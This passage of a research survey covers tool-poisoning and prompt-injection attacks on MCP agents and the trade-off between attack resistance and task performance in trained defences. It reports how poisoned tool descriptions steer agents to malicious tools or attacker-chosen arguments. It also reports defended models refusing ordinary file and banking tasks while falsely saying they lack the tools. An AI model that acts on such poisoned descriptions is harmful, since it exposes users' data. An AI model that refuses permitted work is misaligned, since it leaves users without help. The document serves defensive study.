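*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both resistance to attacks and task performance. It tested ten models on 2,000 attack cases built from 65 user tasks, using working MCP tools instead of simulated ones. The cases cover 12 types of attack, some through tool descriptions and others through tool names, parameters or outputs.

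Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate, 19.7%, but it completed only 34.1% of users' tasks while under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most, 86.4%, but also had the highest attack success rate, 60.9%. Carrying out an attack in this benchmark takes some skill with tools, so a weak model can look secure because it is bad at following instructions, whether they come from users or attackers.

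To combine the two sides, Zhang and colleagues multiply them into a score called Net Resilient Performance (NRP):

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

PUA, or performance under attack, is the benchmark's term for utility under attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. A model that never acts has a PUA of zero and therefore an NRP of zero, however secure it is. The benchmark counts a task as completed if the agent's logs include calls to the legitimate tools the task requires, so PUA is closer to a measure of tool selection than to a check on the finished work.

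A defence can reduce attack success and still leave an agent with a worse NRP. Zhang and colleagues added a separate model that inspects the agent's tool interactions and blocks those it considers risky. With GPT-5 as the agent, attack success fell from 37.17% to 33.35%, but PUA also fell, from 84.33% to 70.11%. The NRP therefore fell from 0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717), or 53.0%, to 0.7011 × (1 − 0.3335), or 46.7%. It also fell for two of the Llama models but rose for the other seven models. The defence did not change the agents' weights, so the result illustrates how the NRP works but is not evidence about resistance training.

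NRP has a limitation too, because it uses only requests that come under attack. A model could lose much of its clean accuracy without any effect on its NRP. Zhang and colleagues chose this design deliberately. Attacks such as a falsely promoted tool present the agent with choices that don't arise in a clean setting, so clean performance is a poor stand-in for performance under attack.

Some other benchmarks use the same formula with performance measured without an attack. With Dai and colleagues' figures for GRAFT and clean tool selection, that version gives 14.6% for the undefended model and 48.5% for the trained one, a large improvement. But it doesn't account for how rare attacks are or how much harm they do, and most developers would want to know both before accepting a 15-point loss.

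### When the exchange pays

A simple calculation can take both into account. Let $p$ be the share of requests in which the agent meets a poisoned description, and let $c$ be the number of failed ordinary requests that are as bad as one successful attack.

With Dai and colleagues' figures, the expected cost per request is

$$\text{undefended: } (1-p)\times 0.067 + p\,c \times 0.844$$

$$\text{trained: } (1-p)\times 0.220 + p\,c \times 0.378$$

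Training adds 15.3 points of failure on clean requests and removes 46.6 points of attack success on poisoned ones. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{15.3}{46.6\,c}$$

Training is worthwhile if the share of poisoned requests is above this break-even share. The table shows the break-even share for three values of $c$, and how it varies over the two intervals for the loss worked out earlier.

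| Cost of an attack ($c$) | Loss of 15.3 points | Loss of 8 to 23 points | Loss of 1 to 29 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% to 33% | 2% to 38% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.7% to 4.7% | 0.2% to 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.02% to 0.6% |

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, 1% of which involve a poisoned tool description. Training prevents about 47 successful attacks but causes about 1,515 additional failures on the clean requests, or more than 30 failures for each attack prevented. That trade may be well worth making if each attack would leak a private key, but it is clearly not if the attacks only divert plain-text reports to a competitor's file reader.

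The calculation simplifies a lot. It treats every ordinary failure as equally bad, although a user can easily repeat some requests but not others. It also counts a resisted attack as a full success, even if the agent did nothing for the user. If the trained model often resists by failing to act, the benefit is smaller and the break-even share is higher.

The calculation also assumes a fixed attacker, with GRAFT representing all attacks, but training worked better against some of the others. Against the Combined template, it reduced attack success by 75.4 points, which lowers the break-even share at $c$ = 10 from 3.2% to 2.0%. A real attacker might also adapt to the defence, or give up and look for an easier target. Some hosts ask the user to approve each call, which could stop attacks counted here as successful.

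The benefit depends most on how vulnerable the model was before training. The attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, most of them explicit commands, succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Even if training stopped all of these attacks, if it lowered Opus 4.8's clean accuracy by the same 15.3 points, then at $c$ = 10 it would be worthwhile only if more than half of all requests involved a poisoned description. For Nova Pro, the threshold could be as low as 3.0%. Nobody has published the loss in clean accuracy for either model, and attacks optimised like GRAFT would probably succeed more often against Opus 4.8 than those commands did.

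### How common poisoned descriptions are

There is no good estimate of $p$. Two studies counted suspicious servers, with very different results.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries, which are public directories of MCP servers. An automated scan covered only the servers whose tools the software could extract, about 31,000 from four of the registries. It found suspicious tool descriptions on 18 of them, or about 0.06%. Most were demonstrations of the attack, and five referred to other tools in ways that could accidentally confuse an agent. The scan looked for suspicious phrases and attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed most implicit poisoning.

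Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and recorded tool-poisoning findings on 47 of them, or 11%. The category includes both instruction-like text in descriptions and servers that change their tool definitions during a session without notifying the agent, which a careless developer could do with no bad intent. Of 464 servers that Padilla had confirmed in one scan, 193 were gone three days later, which suggests that a fair number were experiments with few users.

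At $c$ = 10, the break-even share of 3.2% falls between the two rates. But neither rate estimates $p$, which is a share of requests, not servers. Popular servers receive far more requests than obscure ones. An agent connected to one poisoned server may also have the malicious description in its context for every request, even if the attack works only on some of them.

The risk therefore varies widely between deployments. If a company limits its agents to a few tools it has checked itself, $p$ may be close to zero, and the loss in clean accuracy would bring almost no benefit. For an agent that connects to unfamiliar servers while working, $p$ could be well above any average for the whole ecosystem.

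## What training against other prompt injections does to tool use

StruQ, SecAlign and SecAlign++ all train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, such as documents and tool outputs. A model trained this way also resists some commands in poisoned tool descriptions, but hardly any false claims. StruQ and SecAlign can severely impair an agent, while SecAlign++ seems to do it little harm.

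### Attacks on the choice of tool

In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested StruQ and SecAlign against ToolHijacker, their own attack on tool selection. ToolHijacker targets agents with large tool libraries, where a search program called a retriever shortlists the tool descriptions closest to the request (five in this test) and the model picks one tool from the shortlist. For the attack to succeed, the poisoned description has to make the shortlist and the model then has to choose that tool over the others.

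The attacker adds a single tool to the library without seeing the other tools or accessing the agent's model. An automated search improves the tool's description using stand-in requests, tools and models. In one version, a language model rewrites the text, and in the other, a model's gradients are used to choose individual tokens.

The researchers used two tool libraries, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks and collected 100 differently worded requests per task. They tested defended models that the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had released, and these models are now old. The table gives the percentage of requests for which these models chose the malicious tool.

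| Training | Library | Rewritten by a language model | Optimised with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | MetaTool | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| StruQ | ToolBench | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| SecAlign | MetaTool | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| SecAlign | ToolBench | 90.4 | 87.4 |

Some attacks on ToolBench failed because the retriever left the malicious tool off the shortlist, which happened about 3% to 5% of the time. When the tool was on the shortlist, the defended models chose it at least 88% of the time. Rates for eight undefended models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from 70% to 100%. SecAlign reduced the attack's success more than StruQ did, but neither came close to stopping it.

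According to Shi and colleagues, the defences fail because the malicious descriptions contain no obvious instructions. They describe what the tool does and which tasks it suits, as honest descriptions do, so training a model to ignore commands helps little.

The researchers did not report how accurately the defended models chose tools when there was no attack, so the test does not show whether the training made ordinary tool selection worse. It does show that the models could still answer in the required format, since they named either the malicious tool or a correct one in at least 99% of the attacked cases.

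### Attacks on a tool's arguments

In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter SecAlign++ models that Meta released. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the models Meta had trained to make the defended versions. Comparing each pair gives an estimate of the training's effect.

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in per cent against the undefended model, then against the trained one. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the target tool with the attacker's value and none of five detectors flags the description. The table omits four attacks that the detectors nearly always caught, because the training's effect can't be measured from scores near zero. The benchmarks are small, with 16 items from MCP Security Bench (MSB), 18 from MCP-SafetyBench and 75 from MCPTox.

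| Attack | MSB, 8B | MSB, 70B | MCP-SafetyBench, 8B | MCP-SafetyBench, 70B | MCPTox, 8B | MCPTox, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 94 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 72 → 72 | 83 → 89 | 63 → 60 | 62 → 56 |
| AttackMove | 38 → 19 | 50 → 0 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 56 | 19 → 9 | 35 → 16 |
| MCP-ITP | 69 → 38 | 75 → 25 | 44 → 44 | 11 → 44 | 3 → 0 | 7 → 4 |
| CTH-Luna | 75 → 81 | 69 → 69 | 67 → 61 | 61 → 89 | 41 → 35 | 40 → 35 |
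| CTH-Terra | 63 → 56 | 69 → 50 | 33 → 33 | 44 → 72 | 24 → 15 | 31 → 24 |
| PISmith-Nano | 56 → 63 | 69 → 56 | 50 → 50 | 61 → 61 | 32 → 23 | 32 → 31 |

GRAFT, which presents the attacker's value as part of the tool's normal specification, worked about as well after training as before, with its success falling by at most 6 points. AttackMove and MCP-ITP add a command to an otherwise accurate description, and training sharply reduced their success on MSB, especially with the 70B model. On MCPTox, training also cut AttackMove's success by about half.

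However, the training did not stop commands reliably. CTH-Luna also uses commands, and its success rate hardly changed on MSB or MCPTox. On MCP-SafetyBench, five of the six attacks became more successful against the 70B model after training. MCP-ITP's success rate rose from 11% to 44%, but with only 18 items, that is an increase from 2 successes to 8. MCP-ITP's success rate had also been unusually low against the undefended 70B model, compared with 33% to 50% against every other undefended model. AttackMove's results are harder to compare, because Dai and colleagues optimised its descriptions separately for each model.

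Length seems to explain why some injected commands still worked after training. CTH-Luna's descriptions average 805 tokens, compared with 70 for GRAFT's. When the researchers shortened them to about GRAFT's length, CTH-Luna succeeded in 69% of MSB cases against each undefended model, but in only 25% against the trained 8-billion-parameter model and 6% against the trained 70-billion-parameter model. The success rate of the short version of PISmith-Nano fell from 38% to 12% on the smaller model and from 44% to 6% on the larger one. The models had trained on fairly short injected tasks, so a long story containing a few commands may not look enough like an injection.

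### Why false specifications get through

SecAlign++ teaches a model to trust the system message, which normally contains the tool descriptions. A model that had learned this perfectly would follow a command in a poisoned description. But the trained models resisted many short commands, which suggests that they had also learned to react to text that looks like an injection, wherever it appears.

Models trained against other prompt injections have little to react to in GRAFT's tool descriptions. Dai and colleagues counted 0.6 commanding phrases per 100 tokens in them, compared with 3.5 for AttackMove and 4.0 for MCP-ITP. If the description of `open_document` misstates which file the tool should open, a model that relies on it can open the wrong file without obeying any command.

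Moving descriptions into the input role, which is meant for untrusted text, would probably not solve this. To test how well a SecAlign++ model treats instructions as data, Chen and colleagues put 804 imperative sentences in the input role and asked the model to rewrite each one more concisely. Llama 3.3 70B did this correctly 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% afterwards. Training made the model much better at using such text as information without carrying it out. But a false claim about a tool is also information, so this skill offers no protection against it.

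Shaikh and Montaruli argue more broadly that a model cannot tell a legitimate instruction from an illegitimate one with the same structure in a tool description without extra information about where the text came from, which MCP doesn't supply. This is convincing for an instruction to prefer one file reader over another, but too strong as a general claim. A model can recognize a command to steal data by its content, and the best models in their tests rejected nearly all such commands.

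### The developers' figures on cost

Chen and colleagues' original SecAlign paper mentioned agents only as a possible further use. The later *Meta-SecAlign* paper tested agents on AgentDojo and on WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | SecAlign++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no attack (97 tasks) | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
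| AgentDojo, under attack | 43.4 | 7.9 | 79.5 |
| WASP, no attack (37 tasks) | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |

SecAlign reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero, but the agent completed only 6 of the 97 tasks. The damage again barely showed up in general knowledge tests. The SecAlign model scored 85.8% on MMLU, only half a point below the undefended model.

SecAlign++ avoided this collapse only with both of its main changes, which were training the model on its own answers and varying where injections appeared in the data. When the model trained on its own answers but injections appeared only at the end of the data, it completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. It also completed 15.5% when injection positions varied but the answers came from the older OpenAI model. Using answers from GPT-5 instead raised the figure to 57.7%, compared with 84.5% when the model trained on its own answers.

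Chen and colleagues examined the logs and found that the undefended Llama often produced no executable tool call or kept restarting its calls. The training removed both faults, for reasons they could not determine, so the results don't establish that resistance training makes agents better. Fixing these faults may also be why some attacks on MCP-SafetyBench became more successful, since a model that calls tools more reliably can carry out more attacks.

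On other models, SecAlign++ slightly reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack:

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign++ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7 | 54.6 |

These losses amount to one task for the smallest model and two for each of the others, and they average 1.7 points. If the runs were independent, an approximate 95% interval would run from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of 9. The true loss could therefore be zero or fairly substantial, but a loss of 15 points looks unlikely.

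Even so, these figures don't contradict the 15.3-point loss from Dai and colleagues' own training. AgentDojo scores whole tasks, so it can miss a poor choice between tools that do similar jobs. More importantly, SecAlign++ treats tool descriptions as trusted text, so it never teaches the model to discount them. That may be part of the reason it lowers performance so little, and it would also help explain why GRAFT still works. Dai and colleagues' training did teach the model to discount descriptions, and it lowered both GRAFT's success and clean tool-selection accuracy. The small loss from training against injected documents is therefore weak evidence that training against poisoned descriptions would do little harm to tool use.

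Chen and colleagues did not report AgentDojo completion for their 8B model. *LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on another training defence, compares that model with the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, but without tools. The defended model scored 75.2% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit, checkable instructions, while the undefended model scored 80.3%. Its MMLU score was less than a point lower. Tool calls also have to follow exact rules, so the drop on IFEval may point to problems for agents.

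The 70B model also did worse on harder agent tasks. It completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on a more dynamic benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026). Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and more than four times as often on AgentDyn. These results suggest that a good AgentDojo score is a poor guide to how the model will perform elsewhere. They do not show how much the training hurt performance, because an undefended model might have the same drop in completed tasks.

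### The Autonomy Tax

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small models with and without resistance training on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, allowing ten steps per task. The agents used ReAct, a format in which the model writes its reasoning and each tool call as text, then reads the result. Li and Zhao also added harmless phrases that resembled attacks to about 30% of the tool outputs, to see whether these would disrupt the trained models.

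The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent's first action was valid, and the share that the paper counts as completed.

| Model | Training | Valid first action (%) | "Completed" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign++ | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
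| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

The agent takes its first action before reading any tool output, so the added phrases cannot have caused these early failures. Most of the StruQ models' failures were malformed outputs, whereas the SecAlign models explicitly refused. In one example, a user asks for the quarterly report in a documents folder. The undefended Llama lists the folder's files and finds the report. The SecAlign version replies that it cannot interact with file systems, although the prompt gives it tools to do so.

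The software running the agent treats a refusal or malformed call as a recoverable error and asks the model to try again. If the model keeps giving the same answer, an early failure can use up all the steps allowed for the task. In another example, a SecAlign model checks a bank balance correctly but then produces no action nine times in a row, so it never makes the transfer the user requested.

### What "completed" means

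Li and Zhao define a completed task as one that the agent finishes with a correct result. In every row of their results, completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so no task is recorded as finished with a wrong answer, even though small models commonly fail this way. According to an appendix, the software treats a task as complete when the agent finishes, even if the result is wrong. The reported completion figures therefore probably include every task the agent finished, correctly or not.

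The results for StruQ on Llama 3 8B suggest the same. The agent ended 40 tasks within two steps, but its first action was valid in only 22. So in at least 18 tasks, it failed on the first step and finished on the second without using a tool, and it can hardly have solved all of these correctly. The undefended Llama 3 8B's score of 86.6% is also implausibly high as a measure of success, since GPT-5 achieved only 80.4% on the same benchmark in Chen and colleagues' tests.

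If so, the figures are upper limits on the tasks that the agents did correctly. Mistral with SecAlign did collapse, because it ran out of steps on 96 of the 97 tasks. But the undefended Mistral may have solved far fewer than the 49 tasks it finished, in which case training reduced correct results by less than the drop from 50.5% to 1.0% implies. With StruQ, Llama's completion rate fell by only 6 points, but its correct results may have fallen much more, given how rarely the agent's first action was valid.

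Another complication is that some tool outputs contained added phrases that were harmless but designed to resemble an attack, so these completion rates do not strictly measure benign utility. The share of valid first actions is cleaner evidence of how the training affected ordinary tool use.

### How far the losses generalise

The SecAlign models in this study were also trained differently from the original recipe. That recipe used general instructions without tools, and its chosen answer always carried out the user's legitimate task. Li and Zhao describe 30,000 preference pairs based on agent tasks, with "safe" responses as the chosen answers. In the pair they print, the user asks the model to list the contents of a file that contains an injected command. The chosen answer refuses to follow the command but also doesn't list the contents. Training on many pairs like this could easily teach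 a model to refuse ordinary requests, which the SecAlign models did in nearly half of the tasks.

Still, different training data cannot fully explain the problem. Chen and colleagues, who helped develop SecAlign, found an even lower completion rate for it on a much larger Llama model. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that SecAlign can badly damage agents, although the size of the loss seems to depend on the data and the model.

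The case against StruQ is weaker, because a format mismatch might account for many of its malformed outputs. A model trained to wrap its answers in special tags could produce a good tool call that the software fails to recognise. Li and Zhao anticipated this problem, so they removed the tags before their software read each call and inspected the invalid outputs by hand. They report that most failures had other causes, such as refusals, broken structure or calls that violated the required format.

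This rules out the simplest explanation but not every kind of mismatch. A model trained mostly on ordinary answers may format tool calls badly even if it can choose the right tool. In Shi and colleagues' test, a StruQ model nearly always named a tool in the required format, but that task was much easier because the prompt spelled out the format and the model only had to give one name. The contrast suggests that StruQ can leave a model able to name a tool but may make it less able to follow an agent's full format.

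Format also affects SecAlign++. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested the 70B model on InjecAgent with both ReAct text and the structured tool calls that newer models support. In the ReAct tests, the model produced 921 invalid outputs across several settings. In 690 of these, it repeated the tool call it had already made for the user and went no further. In another 179, it invented a tool's output. These failures would hurt an agent's performance in practice, but a developer might avoid some of them by changing the format instead of the training.

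The apparent one-point loss for SecAlign++ in *The Autonomy Tax* is also uncertain, because Li and Zhao compared a defended Llama 3.1 8B with an undefended Llama 3 8B, an earlier version. They describe the newer version as better at following instructions, so it might have scored higher than the older one without the defense, and the true loss might be larger. In a separate run, they marked tool outputs with the input role, as the developers intended, and the completion rate rose to 89.7%. This was 3 points above the same Llama 3 baseline, but this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training because the model versions differ.

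Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are also small and old by current standards. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, is closer to what a developer might use now, and it completed only two fewer AgentDojo tasks after SecAlign++ training. The older recipes have no comparable test on a recent model, and the collapse of Mistral 7B is a poor basis for predicting how they would affect one.

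## Why resistance training lowers clean accuracy

Dai and colleagues' training lowered their model's clean tool-selection accuracy by 15.3 points, but no experiment has isolated the reason. The model may have learned to react to surface features that honest descriptions share with poisoned ones. The DPO loss may have made correct calls less probable as well as the attacker's calls. Or the training may have given the model many examples of discounting tool descriptions and too few of using them. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from text other than tool descriptions.

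### Shortcuts

A model can learn shortcuts from the wording of attacks as well as from their position. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts in Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. In their main test, which contained no attacks, they joined two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, asked the model to answer both, and recorded how often they could not find an answer to each one. They called these cases refusals, although some may have been answers that were garbled or cut short. The table gives the percentage of questions left unanswered on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

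| Model | Training | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 74.0 |

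The trained models usually answered the first question but often ignored the second. They had probably learned to ignore instructions based on their position, since StruQ and SecAlign put every simulated injection at the end of the data. SecAlign++ was designed to avoid this shortcut.

The Llama figures make the problem look worse than it is. The Llama prompt put the second question in the section for untrusted data, where the model had learned to ignore instructions, so leaving it unanswered was partly what the developers wanted. The Mistral prompt kept both questions in one block, so its figures are better evidence.

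The figures for the undefended models are also doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, they come from questions asked one at a time. However, Li and colleagues gave Mistral, with and without StruQ training, 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the trained model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

The paper also reports that training lowered accuracy on topics missing from the training data. But three of the four averages for trained models match those from the two-question prompts, so this drop is probably the same effect counted again.

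Shortcuts based on words could do more damage to tool selection, because honest descriptions use phrases such as "must", "always" and "before using", as do many attacks. Suppose the description of `read_file` says "Always use this tool for plain text". A model that has learned to discount sentences containing "always" would ignore what distinguishes `read_file` from `open_document`. If another description says that the user must approve a file "before using" the tool, the model might skip that step or avoid the tool.

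The evidence that trigger words cause false refusals is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from testing LakeraGuard, an external filter, on prompts with three trigger words each. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of the 113 harmless prompts with trigger words. It still flagged 47.7% of those 113 after the researchers removed the trigger words, so most of the increase had some other cause.

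Fine-tuned models reacted much less to trigger words. The researchers asked them to judge whether each prompt was an injection, which is a different job from carrying out a task. The undefended Llama wrongly flagged 7.1% of the prompts with trigger words, compared with 12.4% after StruQ training and 15.9% after SecAlign. Mistral's rate fell from 2.7% to zero with SecAlign but rose to 15.0% with StruQ, the largest increase, which amounts to 14 prompts.

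A detector's false-alarm rate on one kind of text is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Protect AI's detector flagged 53.9% of the prompts with trigger words. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo but only 0.5% of web pages. Dai and colleagues found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that it flagged at most 1.3% of honest tool descriptions. An agent's own model may be just as inconsistent, so only a test on tool descriptions would show how it reacts to the word "always" in one of them.

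Word triggers do not easily explain the 15.3-point loss, because all the poisoned descriptions in that training came from GRAFT and contain few commands. A model trained on explicit poisoning would have more opportunity to learn such triggers. Still, the training made several command-based attacks much less successful, so the model did become more resistant to commands.

A specific argument value is a more likely shortcut in GRAFT's data, because GRAFT writes the attacker's value into the description. Honest descriptions also contain specific values, as defaults or examples. But a model that ignored those values would mainly get its arguments wrong, whereas the measured loss was in tool choice.

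### How DPO can make the right answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. In the earlier worked pair, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 15. If the chosen answer's had instead fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 22, the loss would still be 0.127, but the chosen answer would be about 14% as likely as before ($e^{-2} \approx 0.135$).

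If the chosen answer was a correct tool call with a probability of 0.70, its probability is now about 0.09. The remaining 0.91 has to go to other outputs, such as calls to other tools, malformed calls or refusals.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. After one small training step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

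$$\delta_w \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\delta_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the current gap. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Both answers become less likely when

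$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 < \langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

For example, let $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ be 4 and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ be 9. If the inner product is 2, the chosen answer gains 2 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 7. If the inner product is 5, the chosen answer loses 1 unit and the rejected one loses 4. The gap between the two log-probabilities grows in both cases, so the loss falls.

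The approximation holds only for a small step on a single pair, but the same pattern appeared in full training runs. When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a summarisation data set, both the chosen and rejected answers tended to become less likely.

They also analysed pairs of answers that differ in only one token. In their simplified model, a DPO step leaves the tokens before the difference almost unchanged, makes the chosen token more likely at the difference, and makes the shared tokens after it less likely. Results from GPT-2 on short statements of sentiment were consistent with this. The chosen answer became more likely when it was a single word, but less likely when both answers continued with the same words, and the drop was larger when this shared ending was longer.

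Many of the pairs in Dai and colleagues' first stage are probably like this, with two calls to the same tool that differ in one argument. A call normally gives the tool's name before its arguments, so if the two calls differ only in a file path, the analysis predicts damage to the tokens after the path but not to the name. It therefore explains a loss of accuracy in arguments better than a loss in tool selection. In a real model, however, all the tokens depend on the same weights, so the damage could spread.

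In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability when a model is trained to prefer one answer to another. This is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as from "Yes" to "yes". But training OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely. These runs used a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither long answers nor conflicting examples can explain the result.

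In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals. Making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and some of the probability went to answers that complied.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, the researchers derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

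$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the internal vector from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen answer, and $h^l_k$ is the corresponding vector for the rejected answer. The score is zero if the two answers have the same vectors and usually negative if they differ a lot. Across subsets of 512 pairs, those with higher scores showed larger falls in the chosen answer's likelihood. When the researchers kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate no longer fell. This is good evidence that pairs with similar answers caused the fall.

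Judged by CHES score, two calls that differ in one argument should carry a higher risk of displacement than a correct call paired with an empty output. Displacement would then come mainly from Dai and colleagues' first stage. But this has to be measured, because the number of edits between two answers did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests. Dai and colleagues did not report CHES scores or the log-probabilities of correct calls.

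Evidence from other defences suggests that displacement cannot explain every loss in tool use. Chen and colleagues reported that SecAlign made the attacker's answers far less likely on Llama-7B "without influencing the desirable outputs". SecAlign's training pairs contrast very different answers, so the theory predicts little displacement. Yet SecAlign badly damaged agents built on other models, and so did StruQ, which doesn't use DPO.

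### A lopsided training signal

Resistance training may also penalise a model for following bad guidance more than it rewards the model for following good guidance. Dhouib and colleagues describe this imbalance for tool outputs. Training repeatedly teaches a model to ignore injected directions but gives it much less practice in following legitimate ones, such as a notice that a form needs a confirmation code. The model can then learn to use tool outputs as information without following any directions in them. In the researchers' tests, some defended models left authorised tasks unfinished in this way.

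The same imbalance could do more harm with tool descriptions, because an agent relies on them to choose between similar tools. In every training pair in Dai and colleagues' first stage, the description conflicts with the user's request and the chosen call follows the request, so training rewards the model for discounting the description.

The clean pairs in the second stage should restore the balance, but they never contrast the right tool with a plausible wrong one, so the model can reduce the loss on them without reading any description. A model that chose tools only by their names and parameters could therefore do well in both stages.

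A model that stopped using tool descriptions after resistance training would still choose correctly when the names make the answer obvious, as with `send_email` and `delete_file`, but it would struggle to choose between `read_file` and `open_document`. Researchers could check for this by running the undefended model on the clean test with the descriptions removed. If the undefended model then failed on the same requests as the trained model, the trained model had probably stopped using descriptions.

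Honest descriptions are hard to protect from this kind of training because they are also instructions. Dai and colleagues left DataSentinel, a well-known prompt-injection detector, out of their tests because it flagged 100% of the honest descriptions from MSB, 85.5% of those from MCP-SafetyBench and 90% of those from MCPTox. They suggest that it reacted to ordinary instructions such as "Execute the SQL statement".

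DataSentinel runs separately from the agent's model, so this is only an analogy for what resistance training might do. The failure is also avoidable, since the eight other defences tested flagged at most 5.5% of the same descriptions. But avoiding false alarms was evidently much easier than telling honest descriptions from GRAFT's. Five of the eight defences were detectors, and even together they missed all of GRAFT's poisoned descriptions on two of the benchmarks and 81% on the third.

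The mix of training data also affects how much a model should trust a warning sign. Suppose a strongly worded instruction appears in 60% of poisoned descriptions and 10% of honest ones. If a share $p$ of all descriptions is poisoned, the chance that a description with such an instruction is poisoned is

$$\frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

If half of the training descriptions are poisoned, this chance is 86%, so treating the wording as a sign of poisoning is usually correct. If only 1% are poisoned when the agent is in use, the chance is about 6%, and a model that still treated the wording as it did in training would discount many honest instructions. Making 90% of the training descriptions honest would lower the chance in training to 40%.

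These rates are invented. A model that could recognise false claims would not need to rely on wording. Dai and colleagues did not report what share of their training pairs was clean, so we don't know how unbalanced their data was.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest experiment would be to produce the missing breakdown of the trained model's mistakes on clean requests. If the model relies on shortcuts, its mistakes should cluster on tools that share a feature, such as the word "always" in the description or a late place in the list. Shuffling the tools or rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning would then change its choices. If the model ignores descriptions, its wrong choices should mostly be tools with plausible names, and rewording the descriptions should make little difference. Displacement is easier to detect from the log-probabilities of the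 correct calls in the training pairs, because displacement would lower these even where the model still chooses correctly.

A second experiment would repeat the training with clean pairs that do contrast plausible tools, such as `read_file` and `open_document`. The model would have to use the descriptions to tell them apart, so clean accuracy should recover if the lopsided signal caused the loss.

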